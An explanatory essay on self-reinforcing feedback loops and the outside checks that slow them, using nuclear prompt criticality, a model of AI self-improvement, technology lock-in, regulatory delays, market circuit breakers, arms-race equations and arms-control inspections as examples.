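In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split atoms, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. The multiplication factor k, the reactor's reproduction number, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. At k = 1 the power is steady, and above 1 it grows. Operators lower k by pushing in control rods, which absorb neutrons.

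More than 99% of the neutrons are "prompt", meaning they appear at the moment of fission. The *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary* in the US Department of Energy (DOE) training handbook on reactor physics gives the time between generations of prompt neutrons as about 0.00005 seconds. At k = 1.001 each generation is only 0.1% larger than the last, but with 20,000 generations a second the power would double every 0.035 seconds. If nothing else intervened, it would grow several hundred millionfold in one second, which is too fast for any mechanical rod to control.

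The remaining neutrons come late, because they are released by fission products that first have to decay. According to DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), this takes 12.5 seconds on average for uranium-235. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, from the same handbook, puts their share at 0.65%. Small as it is, this share dominates the average:

0.9935 × 0.00005 s + 0.0065 × 12.5 s ≈ 0.081 s

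The average generation thus takes about 1,600 times as long as a prompt one. *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004), a course text, calculates an average generation time of 0.091 seconds from slightly different inputs. It divides the average by k − 1 to get the time in which the power grows by a factor of 2.718. With the DOE figures and k = 1.001, that time is about 81 seconds, so the power doubles in just under a minute, which is slow enough for control rods to regulate it.

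The delayed neutrons help only while the chain reaction depends on them. When k reaches about 1.0065, its excess over 1 equals the delayed share, and the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. Physicists call this prompt criticality. Just above it, at k = 1.0075, the power again doubles every few hundredths of a second, until the reactor heats up enough to damp the reaction or breaks apart. An increase in k of less than 1% takes a reactor from steady power to uncontrollable growth. The margin is even smaller for plutonium-239, whose delayed share is 0.21%.

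Most reactors also have damping of their own, because rising power heats the core and this weakens the reaction. But in the type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, steam bubbles in the cooling water strengthened the reaction. The lecture notes *RMBK Boiling Water Reactors & Chernobyl* explain that a stabilising temperature effect compensated for this at high power, and that the control rods could keep the reactor stable but responded slowly. The accident happened at low power, where the compensation was too weak.

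In the reactor, a long reaction delay weakens the brake, but a long loop delay slows the process and gives the brake time to work. A society that cannot make its institutions faster may still be able to slow the loop, which is the idea behind the compulsory waiting period some people have proposed for AI models. By analogy with prompt criticality, such a delay stops helping if the loop can sustain itself through channels the delay does not cover. If a firm has to wait a year before selling a new machine tool but can use it immediately to build the next one, sales will be slower but the tools may improve almost as fast as before.

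### What moves the threshold and what only changes the speed

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out a reproduction number for AI systems that help to develop their successors. His formula is

R = χa/σ

The gain a is the percentage by which a small improvement would raise the productivity of later research. The transmitted share χ (chi) is the part of this gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the successor system. The rate σ (sigma) is the percentage by which the same improvement makes further progress harder, because researchers have used up the easier ideas. If an improvement would raise later productivity by 3%, half of that gain reaches the successor, and the next step becomes 1% harder, then R = aχ/σ = 3 × 0.5 ÷ 1 = 1.5. Because R is above 1, improvements cause larger improvements in the next cycle. When R is below 1, their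 effects fade.

The formula for R does not include money or the number of researchers. In Burtsev's basic model, extra resources speed up progress but use up the easy ideas faster in the same proportion, so R does not change. A funding cut would therefore slow the loop without taking R below 1. An outside check can take R below 1 only by lowering the gain or the transmitted share. If R is 1.5, it would have to cut one of them by more than a third. Burtsev allows that computing power might also raise the transmitted share or the gain, in which case resources would affect R.

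How fast an improvement is amplified also depends on the loop delay. In the limit of very fast research, the growth rate is the natural logarithm of R divided by the loop delay. If R is 1.5 and the delay is one year, the growth rate is 0.405 per year, so the effect of an improvement grows by half each year and doubles in 1.7 years. With a two-year delay, the effect grows by half every two years and doubles in 3.4 years.

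At lower research speeds, resources matter more. Burtsev's equation gives the following doubling times for R = 1.5, where the slowest research advances just fast enough to become about 10% harder each year:

| Research speed | Loop delay of 1 year | Loop delay of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 16 years | 18 years |
| 10 times as fast | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 100 times as fast | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
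| No limit | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

(What doubles here is the lead that a small extra improvement gives over the path the technology would otherwise have taken, not the technology's whole capability.)

The better way to slow a self-reinforcing loop depends on how fast the research is. When research is slow, cutting resources tenfold slows the loop much more than adding a year of delay. When it is very fast, adding a year nearly doubles the doubling time, and the tenfold cut has a slightly smaller effect.

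Burtsev admits that nobody has measured the gain, the transmitted share or the hardening rate for AI research. His scenarios are illustrative and use assumed values. In one, R stays below 1 and high capability still arrives after 74 years instead of 96, so feedback can matter even below the threshold. He also points out that rapid progress doesn't show that R is above 1, since a large budget can also produce it. A loop whose R has only just passed 1 accelerates too slowly for anyone to notice. Until someone can measure R, it is a poor basis for an automatic trigger.

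Two laboratories can cross the threshold together when neither would alone. Suppose one unit of improvement at either laboratory causes 0.7 units of further improvement there and, through publications, staff moves and shared tools, 0.4 units at the other. On its own, each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.7, so its gains fade. But if both improve by one unit, each gets 0.7 units from its own work and 0.4 from the other's. The total is 1.1, so their gains grow. If the transfer is only 0.2, the total is 0.9 and the gains fade.

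Burtsev proves the general rule for any number of actors, but only for the case without delays. A regulator who examined each laboratory separately would find nothing amplifying in either. Under the same rule, weakening the transfer can bring the pair's reproduction number below 1 without any limit on what happens inside the laboratories. Restraining only one laboratory can also be enough. If a law cut one laboratory's internal value from 0.7 to 0.3 and left the transfer at 0.4, the pair's reproduction number would fall to about 0.95, even with the other laboratory unchanged. A milder law that cut the value only to 0.6 would leave the pair at about 1.05.

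### Enough kinds of response

A fast, strong brake may still be the wrong one for the problem. The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under this law, roughly speaking, a regulator needs as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different treatment.

Suppose a regulator faces twelve kinds of disturbance and has three possible responses, and that different disturbances met with the same response always lead to different outcomes. At most three disturbances can then lead to any one outcome, one for each response, so the twelve disturbances produce at least four outcomes whichever responses the regulator chooses. To get the same outcome every time, it would need at least twelve responses.

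An agency that can only approve or refuse a product has too few responses if some products need a warning label, others a different design and others a trained operator. As an industry invents new kinds of product, the agency needs new kinds of response, and a larger budget for the old ones won't supply them. But it needs this variety only if the outcomes differ in some way that people care about. A government that wants to keep total emissions of a chemical below a ceiling can accept thousands of different outcomes at individual factories, so a few simple rules may be enough. It can also reduce the variety it has to regulate, for instance by licensing only a handful of standard designs, so that its inspectors have fewer kinds of fault to look for.

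## Acting too late: slow rules and automatic triggers

Outside checks usually begin late because people seldom restrain a technology until they have seen what is wrong with it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the resulting problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government could change it cheaply but does not know what to change. By the time the harm is clear, years later, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

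His example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission on motor cars thought dust from untarred roads was the most serious problem. Hardly anyone was thinking about air pollution. By the time smog made exhaust fumes impossible to ignore, millions of people lived in places they could reach only by car.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised governments to prefer technologies they could correct quickly and cheaply if the choice turned out to be a mistake. Genus and Stirling's critical review, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connects his work with incrementalism, the practice of moving in small steps and adjusting after each one.

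The dilemma does not prove that control is impossible. People learn more about the harm as changing course gets harder, and if they learn fast enough, there is a period in which a government knows enough and can still act. The length of that period depends on how quickly changing course gets harder.

### Why late changes cost so much

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur built a simple model in which two technologies compete for buyers and each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose that in the 1890s half of all buyers prefer petrol cars and half prefer steam cars, and each buyer values his favourite at $950 more than the other. Every sale of one type also makes that type worth $100 more to the next buyer, because mechanics learn to repair it and makers learn to improve it.

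If petrol gets ten sales ahead, its lead is worth $1,000, and even buyers who prefer steam choose petrol. From then on the lead can only grow. This is lock-in. Arthur assumed that the two kinds of buyer turn up in random order, so until lock-in the lead goes up and down like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. In this example one side gets ten ahead after a hundred sales on average. Steam's chance of winning is its distance from defeat divided by the distance between defeat and victory. At the start that is 10/20, or 50%. If steam happens to be five sales ahead, it is 15/20, or 75%. (The web page *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives this result but swaps the two technologies in its formula for equal numbers of buyers.)

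Suppose that a government wants steam to win. If it acts at the start, it has to offer the first buyer about $950, the second $850 and so on, down to $50 for the tenth. After that steam needs no more help, and the total is about $5,000. If the government waits until petrol is 1,000 sales ahead, a buyer who prefers petrol will want about $101,000 to choose steam, so a subsidy of $5,000 per car would achieve nothing. The government would have to pay 1,010 buyers in a row, in slowly falling amounts, at a total cost of about $51 million.

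The contrast is exaggerated, because no car keeps gaining $100 in value with every sale. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of Arthur's model, noted that two technologies can share a market once the gains from adoption run out, and left open how much of the real economy the model fits. But Arthur advised governments to favor one technology at the outset, because a small subsidy comes too late after lock-in and a very large one merely drives out the other technology. Governments know least at the outset about which technology to support, and Arthur conceded that a technology's eventual benefits may be hard to establish.

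The real contest between petrol and steam may have gone much like this. Arthur dates petrol's decisive lead in North America to 1896–1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol. He cites engineering studies from the 1970s suggesting that a well-developed steam car might have been at least as good, but advises caution about such claims. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes a similar history for the light-water reactor, which came to dominate nuclear power largely because of its early start, although many considered other designs better.

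Arthur's buyers can choose freely at any time, and only the product's value keeps them. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the electricity industry in *Networks of Power* (1983), paid more attention to the people and organisations behind a technology. He coined the term "technological momentum" for the inertia that a large system acquires. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that engineers have spent years learning one way of doing things, factories make parts that fit only this system, and banks have lent money against it, so all of them lose if the system changes. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, likewise attributes the second half of Collingridge's dilemma to the groups that have formed around a technology and want it to continue.

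The two explanations suggest different remedies. If users stay with a technology because everyone else uses it, a government has to move many of them at once, for example by setting a date for the switch. If the resistance comes from engineers and investors, it may help to retrain or compensate them. Hughes thought that momentum makes other paths harder to reach but does not make a system unstoppable. The sooner people try to change course, the less momentum they have to overcome.

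### Where the years go

Lawyers who write about technology call the mismatch between fast technology and slow law the "pacing problem". Larry Downes (2009), in *The Laws of Disruption*, put it as a contrast between technology, which changes exponentially, and social, economic and legal systems, which change in small steps. This makes the law sound uniformly slow, but the reaction delay has several parts. Somebody has to notice a harm, enough people have to agree on a remedy, a legislature has to pass it, an agency has to enforce it, and the courts have to deal with those who object. Two laws show how differently the time can divide up:

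| Stage | US car safety law | EU data protection regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Official inquiry begins | July 1956 | July 2009 |
| Government proposes a law | March 1966 | January 2012 |
| Law passes | September 1966 | April 2016 |
| Main rules apply | January 1968 | May 2018 |
| From inquiry to rules | 11½ years | nearly 9 years |

American doctors had noticed the problem long before Congress held its first hearings in 1956. In the 1930s the Detroit surgeon Claire Straith was already urging carmakers to pad the dashboards that injured his patients' faces. But manufacturers and safety organisations mostly blamed drivers for the deaths, so reformers spent their effort on driver training and better roads. The hearings did not change this. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965, and four months later the president of General Motors had to apologise to a Senate committee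 because his company had hired detectives to investigate Nader. Congress then passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act within six months of President Johnson's proposal, so a faster legislature would have shortened the decades of delay by a few months at most.

In the European Union, legislating was the longest stage. The European Commission spent two and a half years preparing its proposal for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Members of the European Parliament then submitted nearly 4,000 amendments, and the member states did not agree on a common position until June 2015. After the final vote, companies had two more years to comply.

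Enforcement and litigation then took longer for some rules than for others. French campaigners complained about Google within days of the GDPR taking effect, the French regulator fined the company €50 million in January 2019, and the country's highest administrative court rejected Google's appeal in June 2020. The American rule on airbags took much longer. The safety agency first proposed in 1969 that cars should protect people who don't fasten their seat belts. Carmakers sued, successive governments weakened, restored and withdrew the requirement, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the latest withdrawal was unlawful. Airbags or automatic belts did not become mandatory in all new cars until September 1989.

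The European law took less time to arrive, but the technology it regulated grew more during the delay. The number of motor vehicles registered in the United States rose from about 65 million in 1956 to about 94 million in 1966, a doubling time of 19 years, so the 11½-year delay lasted only about 0.6 doubling times. Facebook grew from 250 million users in July 2009 to 2.2 billion in the spring of 2018, about three doublings in less than nine years. That is about twice the delay at which the simple brake described earlier fails, although that limit does not strictly apply because neither law tried to hold the number of cars or users at a fixed level. The comparison still gives an idea of how much more had come to depend on the technology by the time the rules took effect.

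### How late is the law really?

Some laws already restrained carmakers before 1968 and internet companies before 2018. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) argues that much of the talk about law lagging behind technology is too general. Most legal rules apply to new technologies unchanged. Laws against fraud, for example, cover fraud by email as well as by post. She identifies four situations that cause trouble: a new activity may need its own rule, it may be unclear how an existing rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or a rule may have lost its purpose.

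The history of the car fits her account well. In 1916 New York's highest court applied the ordinary law of negligence to hold Buick liable to a driver whose car had collapsed because of a defective wheel. But in 1966 a federal appeals court ruled that General Motors had no duty to design its cars to protect people in a collision. The old law covered defects that caused accidents but not designs that made injuries worse. Congress had to fill that gap, which was much narrower than car safety as a whole.

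The EU adopted a data protection directive in 1995, three years before Google was founded. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to search engines and ordered Google to remove certain links to old information when the people concerned asked. Broad rules can therefore be in place before a technology is, so the pessimists are wrong that institutions always react too slowly. But a court has to work out what a broad rule means in each new case, and here the judgment came four years after the original Spanish complaint in 2010.

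Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, objects to early rules. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) he argues that governments should by default let people experiment with new technologies and deal with harms as they arise, through courts, insurance and existing consumer law. He writes that making policy for the worst case also prevents the best case. Politicians underestimate this loss because nobody can point to the inventions that an early rule discouraged. He makes an exception for harms that are clearly serious, immediate and irreversible.

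London's electricity supply illustrates what he fears. Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act in 1882, the year the first central power stations opened in London and New York, so the law was not late. Hughes (1991) recounts in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* that this and later laws tied electricity companies to parish and county boundaries, because local governments wanted to be able to regulate the companies or buy them. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electricity companies or municipal suppliers and 70 power stations, which used 49 types of supply system and ten frequencies. Chicago had one system with a few large stations. Londoners paid more for electricity than Chicagoans and used less. Hughes attributes the difference to politics, because British engineers were just as competent and could buy the same equipment.

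The law worked for those who wanted local control. This early rule shaped the technology for decades, as Arthur's model would predict, but it also became hard to change. Parliament did not begin to connect the local systems into a national grid with a single frequency until 1926. Early rules therefore carry a similar risk to early technologies, because people build around both.

Thierer's argument depends on how easily people can undo the harm. Expensive electricity was a burden, but Parliament could fix it later. Waiting is much riskier when a technology gains adopters quickly and each one makes the next more likely, because the courts and insurers Thierer relies on act after the damage, when changing course is hardest. *Momentum* points out that Western governments usually regulated large technical systems only after the systems had grown, often because no official could have foreseen the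 effects. So these countries have mostly tried Thierer's default already, and the results include both cheap electricity in Chicago and decades of avoidable road deaths.

### Five seconds in Chicago

A government can react faster by deciding in advance what it will do if some measured quantity reaches a certain level. When that happens, nobody has to propose or pass anything. American stock exchanges have used such automatic triggers since 1988, the year after the crash of October 1987. These "circuit breakers" pause trading if prices fall by a set amount.

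Markets are a severe test of outside checks because their self-reinforcing loops can run in seconds. In the best-known case, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then quickly rebounded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*. The main official account is a joint report by the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

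At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling that day, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Among the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little at any time. They soon had as many contracts as they wanted and began selling too, largely to each other.

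*High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, a set of slides by the economist Albert "Pete" Kyle, describes the loop this set off. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, a program that follows the 9% rule sells about 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, although nobody new wants to buy. The fast traders pass those extra contracts around too, which raises the volume again. The regulators called this passing around "hot potato" trading. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

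Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that all investors trading for longer-term reasons sold about 80,000 contracts in that time and bought only about 50,000. Intermediaries bought the rest. Some of them bought E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. *The Flash Crash* quotes the official report as saying that by 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders for E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the earlier level.

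At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it for moments when sell orders were about to set each other off and push the price out of a set range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. According to the official findings, which Drum (2010) quotes in *Mother Jones*, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and then rose.

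The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, even as prices rose. This is good evidence that the large order alone was not enough to push prices down and that the pause had interrupted something else. But this was a single event, and low prices might have brought buyers back at about that moment anyway. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with letting traders supply the missing buy orders, but it was evaluating its own safeguard. The pause is also weak evidence about outside checks, because the exchange earns fees from the trading it interrupts and is therefore part of the loop, although a regulator could require the same safeguard.

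The trigger used only a price and a set of pending orders, so it could work without anyone understanding the crash. The official report took nearly five months, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the fall through orders he never meant to carry out.

The pause had no effect on individual shares, because they traded elsewhere. While the E-mini was recovering, many automated traders in the stock market had stopped buying, and some shares had no real buyers. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The stock market had its own circuit breaker, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow, which the index did not quite reach. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m. under the rules.

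### Four days in China

After Chinese share prices crashed in the summer of 2015, the authorities wanted a circuit breaker of their own. According to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016), regulators published a draft rule in September and announced in December that it would apply from the first trading day of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end trading for the day, according to C3S, an Indian research centre on China.

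The index reached both thresholds on the first day, 4 January. The 5% halt came shortly after 1:10 p.m., and the fall reached 7% within minutes of the restart. On 7 January, the rule's fourth trading day, the market closed for the day 29 minutes after opening, including the 15-minute pause. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reported that the authorities suspended the rule that evening.

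Many commentators concluded that the circuit breaker had made the panic worse. *Circuit breakers*, from CISI, a professional body for people in finance, explains why it might have. If the market is down 4% and trading may soon stop, anyone who expects prices to fall further has a reason to sell at once, before getting stuck with the shares. The selling brings the halt closer and gives others the same reason to sell. Through this "magnet effect", a trigger can add another feedback loop to the one it is meant to interrupt.

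Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, studied the effect by modeling a market in which investors know about the rule. In the model, as prices approach the threshold, they swing more widely and trading surges, which makes a halt more likely. For example, an investor who has bought shares with borrowed money can't reduce his position during a halt, so he has to do it beforehand. According to MIT Sloan, where Chen teaches, the researchers compared the same market with and without a circuit breaker and found that the rule generally lowers prices. Their data on real markets agreed with the model's predictions.

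The Chinese data are less clear. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* examined trading within the day and found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% thresholds. The rule stopped trading on only two days, so neither finding about China can be very firm. Investors also had another reason to sell, because a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders*, written on the day of the first halt. Some analysts expected these shareholders to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares, so prices might have fallen steeply even without a circuit breaker.

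The rule does not seem to have caused the fall, but it probably sped it up in its last stage. After a 5% fall, a further loss of about 2% was enough to close the market for the rest of the day. American thresholds are now 7%, 13% and 20%, so after the first halt prices have to fall by another 6.5% to trigger the second. The American pause in 2010 lasted five seconds and few people could have seen it coming, so traders also had much less reason to rush to sell before it. Even so, the evidence for circuit breakers in general is limited. BloombergQuint's *Circuit Breakers* describes the research as mostly favourable to having them, but reports little evidence that they calm trading afterwards or reduce panic selling.

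### What a trigger needs

A trigger needs a quantity that can be measured quickly and that the people it restrains cannot easily falsify. Markets produce unusually many such numbers, since computers record the price of every trade. American officials counted road deaths for decades before 1966, but the count did not separate bad driving from bad design, so they could not have concluded from any total that cars needed padded dashboards. A trigger for data protection would be even harder to design, because it is not obvious what to count. The number of users is easy to obtain but is a poor measure of harm, and misuse of personal data is hard to count because it is often secret.

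The threshold has to be high enough to leave ordinary activity alone and low enough to give the brake time to work. It also has to keep up as the process grows. The American stock market circuit breaker of 1988 originally halted trading when the Dow fell 250 points, which was about 12% at the time. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the figure to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was less than 5%. On 27 October the Dow fell 350 points, trading stopped for half an hour, and within 25 minutes of the restart a second threshold closed the market for the day. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year. A legal limit in fixed units will become outdated in the same way, and faster if the technology doubles every few months. But a fixed limit is right for a harm that depends on the absolute amount, such as the total emissions of a poison, because a percentage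 limit would let the harm grow.

If people can see the threshold coming, they may rush to beat it. Suppose a law will stop all new plants of some kind once there are 100. When there are 90, every company that wants a plant has a reason to start building immediately, and companies may finish the last ten plants years earlier than they would have without the law. A gradual brake, such as a tax that rises a little with each plant, avoids this because there is no single moment to beat, but it does not guarantee a particular ceiling.

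Whoever runs the trigger also needs authority over every place where the activity can continue. The pause in Chicago worked because E-minis traded only on that exchange. American shares traded on about a dozen exchanges and many private venues, so in June 2010 the SEC began requiring all of them to pause trading in a share at the same time if its price moved too far. A country that restrains trading at home faces the same problem because trading can move abroad, as it did when Sweden taxed share trading.

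Finally, the rule has to specify how the activity starts again. Five seconds were enough for the computers that dominated E-mini trading to send new orders. But FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee warned that five seconds might be too short after important news, which people need time to read. A pause helps most when something useful can happen during it. In China, traders had a 15-minute pause, and many of them apparently used it to plan how to sell before the next threshold.

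For slower technologies, regulated companies have more reason to solve the problem if they must pass a safety test before restarting than if they can wait out a fixed period. Someone has to judge the test, which brings back part of the slow process. But by then the activity has stopped, and the burden of further delay falls on those who want to resume it.

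## Rivalry between states: arms races and arms-control treaties

An exchange can stop trading for five seconds because everyone who trades there has to obey it. No institution has that authority over two states in an arms race, so the main outside check on each state is the other, acting through a treaty that both must accept and either can leave.

### Reaction and restraint

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to write equations for the causes of war while he served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the ones for an arms race between countries A and B:

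dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is A's level of arms and y is B's. The reaction terms k and l measure how strongly each country arms in response to the other's weapons. The restraint terms a and b measure how strongly each country's own weapons discourage it from buying more, which Richardson attributed to fatigue and expense. The grievances g and h make a country arm even if its rival has no weapons.

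Suppose that A adds one weapon and keeps it. B then adds l/b weapons, the number at which its own restraint balances the new threat. A responds to each of those with k/a weapons. A's first weapon therefore leads it to add kl/(ab) more, which is the reproduction number of the race. If ab is greater than kl, each exchange is smaller than the last, and both countries' arsenals settle at some level. If kl is greater, each exchange is larger than the last, and both arsenals grow without limit.

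In the following examples, restraint is 1 and grievance is 10 on both sides, with time in years:

| A's reaction | B's reaction | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | No limit, both eventually doubling about every 7 years |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | A settles at 2,100, B at 1,900 |
| 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.605 | A settles at 39, B at 53 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Both settle at 22 |

Halving A's reaction stabilises both countries, even though B reacts as strongly as before. But A then has about a quarter fewer weapons than B, which A's generals may find unacceptable, and the equations don't predict whether B would attack. The second row shows that a race can be mathematically stable and still ruinous.

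The loop can also run downwards. If each side feels some goodwill, so that g and h are −2, and both reactions are 1.1, there is a tipping point at an arms level of 20. Both countries arm without limit if they start above it and disarm to zero if they start below it. A single joint cut from 25 to 15 would reverse the race without further agreement.

Peace is harder to keep among three countries than between two because, as Smith mentions, every pair may be stable while the trio is not. For example, if each country has a restraint of 1 and reacts to each of the others with 0.6, the product of any two countries' reactions is 0.36. This is less than the product of their restraints, 1, so each pair alone is stable. With all three, each country's total reaction is 1.2 against a restraint of 1, so the arms race escalates without limit. A treaty between two of them may not stop it.

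The evidence that states behave as Richardson's equations describe is thin. Richardson compared the equations with the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, found exponential growth, and took it as support. As Smith points out, spending would look the same if arms makers in each country had pushed it up regardless of the other side, or if both countries had been responding to a third. India and Pakistan fitted the equations comparatively well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson himself called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are most useful for showing that a check must weaken a reaction, strengthen a restraint or remove a grievance. A treaty that does none of these will be under constant strain.

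### Competition and the fate of those who hold back

A country that reacts weakly ends up with fewer weapons in Richardson's model, but in Allan Dafoe's account of technological determinism it may cease to exist. Dafoe calls the mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Societies adopt different technologies, and those whose technologies bring power or wealth conquer, absorb or out-trade the others. The losing societies that survive copy the winners. Eventually these technologies spread everywhere, even if most people would have preferred a world without them.

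The mechanism weakens as competition weakens, and a society that no rival can reach is free to do as it likes. Dafoe also thinks the scale of analysis matters. Politics can shape a technology within one country over a few decades, as MacKenzie found with missile guidance, but selection has time to work across many countries and several centuries.

Advanced technology can be a weakness even under strong competition. Maas notes that complex supply chains sometimes left states more exposed to ecological shocks. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can become determinists without noticing, and adds that soldiers and political leaders often regard technology as transformative. If leaders buy a weapon because they are sure it will decide the next war, it will spread whether or not they are right, and its spread may be mistaken for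 the result of competitive selection.

### The guns that Japan kept

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1867, is the usual example of a society that gave up a powerful weapon. The arrival of Portuguese matchlocks is traditionally dated to 1543, and Japanese smiths were copying them within a couple of years. By the invasion of Korea in the 1590s, about 30% of Japanese troops carried firearms. In 1979 Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, published a book claiming that the Japanese then abandoned the gun and went back to the sword for more than 200 years. He concluded that people can control technology. A reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (*A Giant Step Back*, 1979) enjoyed the story but doubted that a long peace in a closed feudal country could prove such a general claim.

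The story that Japan gave up guns is largely wrong. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians dismiss it because it does not fit the archives. Peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while its warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and there were 586 guns by 1836. One estimate of the national total is 150,000 to 200,000. After a rebellion in 1637–38, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639 because villagers needed them to keep boar and deer away from the crops.

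The Japanese did stop making war with guns, and they mostly stopped trying to improve them. From 1607 the shogunate restricted gunmaking to approved workshops, and it later paid master gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that they would not look for customers elsewhere. The gunsmiths of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 but at most about 500 a year by the end of the century. In the villages, as Enomoto describes, neighbours decided who could be trusted with a gun, and lords and peasants informally understood that neither would shoot at the other. When villagers took guns to a protest, they fired them as signals.

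The shogunate could do this because it had defeated its rivals at home by 1615 and cut off most foreign contact in the 1630s. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by the blogger lupusyonderboy, quotes the explanation that once the regional lords could not get guns, the government did not need to make any itself. In Richardson's terms, the government no longer had a rival's weapons to react to, and what remained of the arms race faded.

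Military rivalry returned to Japan with the arrival of foreign warships. The American commodore Matthew Perry came in 1853, and British and other Western ships bombarded Satsuma and Chōshū, two of the most powerful domains, in 1863 and 1864. Both domains bought modern rifles, and within a few years they had overthrown the shogunate. The new government introduced conscription in 1873 and built a Western-style army.

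So the case supports Dafoe's mechanism, but only weakly. Military development slowed when competition stopped and resumed when it returned, but this is only one country, and its rulers also wanted to keep weapons away from possible rebels. The case suggests that the shogunate achieved more by ending the rivalry than it could have by banning the gun. It kept military gunnery from developing for about two centuries, a long time for any outside check. But it had no influence over gunmakers in Europe and America, who kept improving their weapons.

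### What else the inspectors would see

Rival states that cannot isolate themselves from the world could still agree to stop arming, and both would save money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, yet agreements to limit weapons are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But a visit that confirms a military base has no forbidden missiles may also show the inspectors how best to attack it.

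Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. A deal without inspectors holds if, leaving out the discount for future gains,

[q + d(1 − q)]S ≥ qG − c

where q is the chance that an attempt to arm in secret succeeds within a given period, d is the chance that the rival detects a failed attempt, S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, G is what the new weapons would gain and c is what the attempt costs. Suppose q is 0.1, S is 10, c is 1 and G is 30. Honesty then pays as long as the rival detects at least 11% of failed attempts, which spies and satellites may manage. If the weapons are more valuable and G is 60, the figure is 44%, and the rival may need inspectors on the ground to reach it.

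But inspectors also make an attack on the inspected state more promising. If that state can safely admit only enough inspectors to catch 30% of attempts to cheat, and its rival needs them to catch 44%, no treaty will satisfy both. If inspections reveal nothing of military value, a deal is possible no matter how tempting cheating is. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

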